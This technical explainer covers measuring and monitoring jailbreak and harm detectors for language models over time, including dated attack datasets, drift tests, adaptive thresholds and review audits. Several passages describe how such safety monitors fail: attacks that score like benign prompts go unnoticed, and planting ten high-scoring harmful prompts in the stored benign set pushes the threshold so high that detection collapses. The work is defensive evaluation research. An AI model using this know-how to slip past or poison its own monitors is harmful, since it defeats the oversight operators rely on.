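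*Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) says that tests meant to represent an app market must date each app by when it was published there. For a harm detector, the equivalent is the date when an attack could first have reached the operator, which may be much earlier than when a researcher added it to a dataset. Labels can also change over time. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset at 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts on an app take about a year to become stable.

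Performance doesn't necessarily fall steadily. *McNdroid* (2026) trained malware classifiers on apps from 2013 and tested them on apps from up to 12 years later. The classifiers did far worse on apps from 2016 onward than on apps from 2014, but their results for 2018 to 2025 were not always worse than those for 2016 and 2017. Two measurements a year apart therefore can't give a reliable rate of decline.

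### Area Under Time

Pendlebury and colleagues summarise a series of results with a measure called Area Under Time (AUT). It is the area under a plot of any chosen metric against time, scaled so that a perfect detector scores 1. For N periods of equal length, with a result of f(k) in period k, the formula is:

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × sum of [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, from k = 1 to N − 1

Suppose that a detector's TPR in four successive quarters is 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.80. The averages of neighbouring quarters are 0.98, 0.935 and 0.85, so:

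AUT = (0.98 + 0.935 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.922

The detector now misses one attack in five, despite its AUT of 0.922. The AUT would be the same if the detector had improved from 0.80 to 0.99 through the same values in reverse order, or stayed at 0.922 all year. The formula also gives the first and last periods half the weight of the others, so the AUT would still be 0.79 if the detector had caught nothing in the last quarter.

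The length of the test can change which detector looks best. Over 24 months, a deep-learning classifier had an AUT of 0.64 for F1, compared with 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. DREBIN was better for the first few months, so an operator who retrained often might have preferred it. *Beyond the TESSERACT* found that the same method's AUT also changes with the years chosen for training and testing, which it calls "temporal luck".

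An evaluator who reports AUT should therefore also give the result for each period and the number of attacks it is based on. The latest result is the most relevant to an operator deciding whether to keep using the detector.

### Ten months of dated attacks

Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, applied chronological testing to harm detectors. Their dataset contains 3,900 attacks and 19,650 benign queries from February to December 2023:

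| Source | Inputs | Origin of the dates |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakChat, a website where users shared and voted on attack templates | About 3,000 attacks | Simulated from votes |
| JailbreakHub, a collection from online forums and other sites | 900 attacks | Recorded by the collection |
| WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations | 19,650 benign queries | Recorded with the conversation |

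To simulate the dates, Piet and colleagues recovered vote counts from 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat and estimated the counts for the days in between. Each of the 76 templates entered the dataset on the day it had the most net votes. The researchers then drew ten attacks for each day. On average, half of the draws represented novices, who choose templates in proportion to total votes, and half represented experienced users, who choose in proportion to how fast the votes are rising. About three-quarters of the attacks therefore have dates from a model of user behaviour rather than from observed use.

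Piet and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter language model as a detector on the first month of data and then froze it. Its FNR, averaged over 28-day windows, rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

They also tested weekly self-training. Each week, the current detector labelled the new inputs, and those labels joined the training data for the next version as if they were correct. This needed no human labels after the first month. These are the TPRs:

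| Detector | Whole test period, 1% FPR | Whole test period, 0.1% FPR | Last month, 1% FPR | Last month, 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen after the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

At an FPR of 0.1%, self-training reduced the average FNR over the whole test period from about 4% for the frozen detector to 0.3%. The frozen detector's FNR in the last month was 5.5%. Weekly retraining with human labels for every input gave the same TPRs as self-training over the whole period.

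The size of the decline is uncertain. When Piet and colleagues repeated the whole-period test with ten random seeds, the frozen detector's TPR had a margin of ±2 percentage points. They ran the last-month test only once, so the difference between 95.8% and 94.5% is weak evidence of decline by itself. The steady rise in the FNR across windows is better evidence, but only 76 templates supply most of the attacks, so one popular template that the detector missed could account for much of the 5.5% FNR. An FPR of 0.1% is also hard to measure in one month. If the benign queries were spread evenly, each month would have about 2,000, and an FPR of 0.1% would mean two false alarms.

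Self-training worked because new attacks were similar enough to old ones for the detector to label them correctly. When the initial detector had only one week of labelled data, self-training gave a TPR of 97.5% at an FPR of 1%, compared with 98.0% for a detector that was never retrained. The self-trained detector caught only 9% of the attacks in one automatically generated family and 12% in another, both absent from the dataset. If it labels such attacks as benign, further self-training will train it to keep missing them.

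These results come from attacks on 2023 models. Piet and colleagues included only human-written, general-purpose attacks that fit in a single message, and they assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) still cites the study as evidence that detectors get worse when new attacks appear. The study supports that general claim, but its rise of about five percentage points in nine months can't be used to forecast losses for current systems, where one new method could cause a much larger and more sudden loss.

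### Watching scores without labels

Labels arrive slowly, but an operator can see every new score immediately. A common way to look for changes is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which compares recent scores with an older reference sample. Let F(s) be the share of scores at or below s. The test finds the largest gap between the two samples:

D = largest value of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

Suppose 95 of 100 reference scores are at or below 0.2, but only 70 of the latest 100 are. These fractions differ by 0.25, so D is at least 0.25. For two samples of 100, a single test at the 5% level requires a D of about 0.19, so this change is significant.

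The test is less sensitive to changes among the highest scores. If an FPR rises from 1% to 5% and nothing else changes, the gap is only 0.04. Each sample would need about 2,300 scores to make that gap significant. Counting how many inputs reach the threshold is a more direct check.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a KS monitor on four text classifiers. Each test stream had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 prompts from one of five new collections, most of them harmful. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with an equal number from the start of the stream. Repeating this with different random settings gave 800 test streams.

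Every stream eventually triggered an alarm. In 694 of them (86.8%), the alarm came after the new prompts began, and a matching stream of benign prompts triggered no alarm. With a window of 100 scores, these alarms took an average of 39.7 prompts. Leong states that this measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of worse accuracy. Any working classifier's scores should change when the prompts go from entirely benign to mostly harmful.

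Leong also inserted real attack prompts from public databases into a benign stream, and the monitor detected the change in 17 of 20 trials. The test didn't use the prompts' dates, and Leong describes it as "not a test on a naturally occurring chronological shift", so it can't show how soon the monitor would detect attacks changing in live traffic.

Leong found a more serious limit in another test, which used 22 attacks that one of the classifiers had missed. The monitor on that classifier's scores failed to detect the change in 38 of 40 trials, because most of the attacks scored about the same as benign prompts. A monitor that uses only a detector's scores is unlikely to detect attacks that the detector scores like ordinary traffic.

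Rare attacks are also hard to notice. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* notes that benign traffic heavily dilutes attacks in a batch of prompts. In a simulation by Leong, 20% of the traffic had to change before the KS monitor could detect it 80% of the time. CUSUM, a method that adds up small increases over time, could detect a change in 4% of traffic after about 930 prompts. But if one conversation in 1,000 is normally an attack, attacks would have to become 40 times as common to make up even 4% of traffic.

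### Moving the threshold as traffic changes

An operator can also adjust the threshold continuously. For a target FPR of 1%, one simple rule is to raise the threshold by 99 small steps after each false alarm and lower it by one step after each benign input that passes. These changes cancel out on average when the detector flags 1% of benign inputs.

This rule requires knowing which inputs are benign. If the operator treats all traffic as benign, the rule instead keeps the flag rate, the share of all traffic that the detector flags, at 1%. That can fail badly during a wave of attacks. For example, if attacks rose from 0.1% to 5% of traffic, keeping the flag rate constant would raise the threshold until the TPR of the detector with an AUC of 0.95 fell from 50% to about 20%.

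Attackers could also influence the data used to set the threshold. Shire and Kim tested this by adding harmful prompts to a stored set of 1,000 supposedly benign ones. With a target FPR of 1%, roughly the ten highest scores determine the threshold. Adding ten high-scoring harmful prompts raised it so far that the probes caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Operators can reduce this risk by limiting who can change the stored set and reading its highest-scoring prompts before each threshold reset.

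More complex methods can fail without an attacker. Leong tried to correct a conformal method after each alarm by giving more weight to stored examples that resembled the new traffic. For three of the four classifiers, the procedure gave almost every stored example the minimum weight, so the weights barely distinguished relevant examples from irrelevant ones. Reducing the classifiers' internal data to 32 numbers per prompt helped two of these three classifiers in one of the tests. But all the stored examples were benign and all the new ones were harmful, so the test provides little evidence about gradual changes in ordinary traffic.

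### When scores change but detection does not

A detector's scores can rise because users have a new interest, because more attackers have arrived, or because the detector has started to make mistakes, so a changed score distribution doesn't necessarily mean worse detection. The monitor also raised alarms on streams from one of Leong's collections in which a limit on text length had removed the harmful passage from two-thirds of the examples, leaving only harmless text in them.

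Ordinary variety in benign prompts can have the same effect. Leong set a KS monitor's alarm level on one set of benign prompts, then tested it on a mixture that included creative writing, code and longer conversations. The share of benign streams that triggered an alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm level on the mixture reduced that share to 2.6%.

After an alarm, the operator still needs to measure the detector's performance. If the underlying model may have changed, the operator can rescore stored prompts, as in Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check. If the traffic has changed, reviewers can label a random sample of recent conversations and calculate the FPR. They can also test the detector on any new attacks they find.

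A narrower test can avoid some irrelevant alarms. Qian and colleagues look for attacks that don't resemble any known source, where a source is one attack method used against one model. A switch from one known source to another changes the distribution but doesn't count as a new threat. Their test, Persist-3, works as follows:

1. For each known source, calculate how unusual the new prompt would be if it came from that source.
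2. Average this evidence over the last ten prompts.
3. Find the known source that fits those ten prompts best.
4. Raise an alarm if even that source fits poorly at three consecutive steps.

Persist-3 detected 45.8% of unseen sources, and a version that used the stream's whole history detected 64.8%. Adding either test to an existing detector increased the share of successful attacks sent for stricter review by 7 to 10 percentage points. The streams consisted of attack prompts, so an operator would first have to separate attacks from benign traffic. The existing detector also doesn't necessarily miss attacks from an unfamiliar source.

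### Labels from flagged conversations

Operators usually have reviewers read only flagged conversations. The resulting labels include only attacks that the detector caught, so the measured TPR is always 100%. Reviewers may also mistake a decline in the detector's performance for a decline in attacks. For example, if 1,000 attacks arrive each month and the detector's TPR falls from 90% to 50%, confirmed attacks fall from 900 to 500.

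Piet and colleagues found attacks in data that was supposed to be benign. They had a language model answer each WildChat query and used a moderation service to flag harmful answers. They then read about 1,200 of the queries that led to those answers and found 54 attacks. Without this check, a perfect detector would have appeared to have an FPR of about 0.27% (54 of 19,704), well above the 0.1% they wanted to measure. More attacks may remain among the queries whose answers looked harmless.

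Random audits of unflagged traffic can reveal missed attacks, but they are expensive when attacks are rare. Suppose that an operator wants to show that the detector misses no more than 10% of attacks. This table uses the rule of three to give the number of unflagged conversations that reviewers must read without finding a single attack:

| Confirmed attacks per million conversations | Missed attacks allowed per million | Unflagged conversations to read |
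|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 30,000 |
| 90 | 10 | 300,000 |
| 9 | 1 | 3,000,000 |

At one minute each, 30,000 conversations take 500 hours.

Reviewers can estimate the number of missed attacks with less reading if they sample more heavily from conversations that score just below the threshold, provided that the operator records the sampling rates. Suppose that 10,000 of a million unflagged conversations score just below the threshold, and reviewers read 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 990,000. If they find eight attacks in the first group, they can estimate that it contains 80. If they find none in the second group, it could still contain almost 3,000. Sampling near the threshold finds ordinary misses efficiently, but it can't rule out a new attack method that gets very low scores.

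Piet and colleagues built a slower detector that can help find such attacks. It checks whether a prompt can make a language model give harmful answers to several other requests. It found about 43% of the attacks that their self-trained detector missed. Its FPR was 1%, so reviewers would have to read about 10,000 of every million benign conversations. Some attacks will evade both detectors, so the operator still needs a random audit to estimate how many remain.

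### Checking again and again

If an operator runs an independent test at the 5% level every week and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%

A monitor that checks after every prompt runs far more tests, although the results are not independent because successive windows share most of their scores. Qian and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that Persist-3 raises a false alarm at any one fixed time, but this limit doesn't cover the chance of a false alarm at some point during months of use.

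For a fixed number of checks, the operator can use the Bonferroni correction, which gives a significance level of about 0.1% for each of 52 weekly tests. This stricter level makes real declines harder to detect, so keeping an 80% chance of detecting a given fall in AUC would take about 2.5 times as many inputs each week. For a fall from 0.90 to 0.85, each sample would need roughly 880 attacks and 880 benign inputs, instead of 350 of each.

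Another option is to set the alarm level from complete benign streams. Leong recorded the largest KS gap in each of 50 benign streams and chose a level that only about 3% of those gaps exceeded. This accounts for repeated checks and overlapping windows, but only for streams of similar length and content. The level was also imprecise because there were so few streams. The measured false alarm rates for the four classifiers ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%.

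For monitoring with no fixed end, an operator can use a betting test. The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it after each score by a factor whose expected value is 1 if nothing has changed. Scores that depart from the reference in the predicted direction increase the stake. If nothing has changed, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the operator can check it after every prompt and raise an alarm at 20.

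This guarantee requires the true average score of unchanged traffic, which the operator has to estimate. In Leong's simulations of 500 prompts, the false alarm rate was at most 0.8% with the true average and up to 4.5% with an average estimated from 500 scores. Because an error in the estimate affects every bet, longer monitoring could push the rate above 5%. Estimating the average from 2,000 scores reduced the highest rate to 2.2%.
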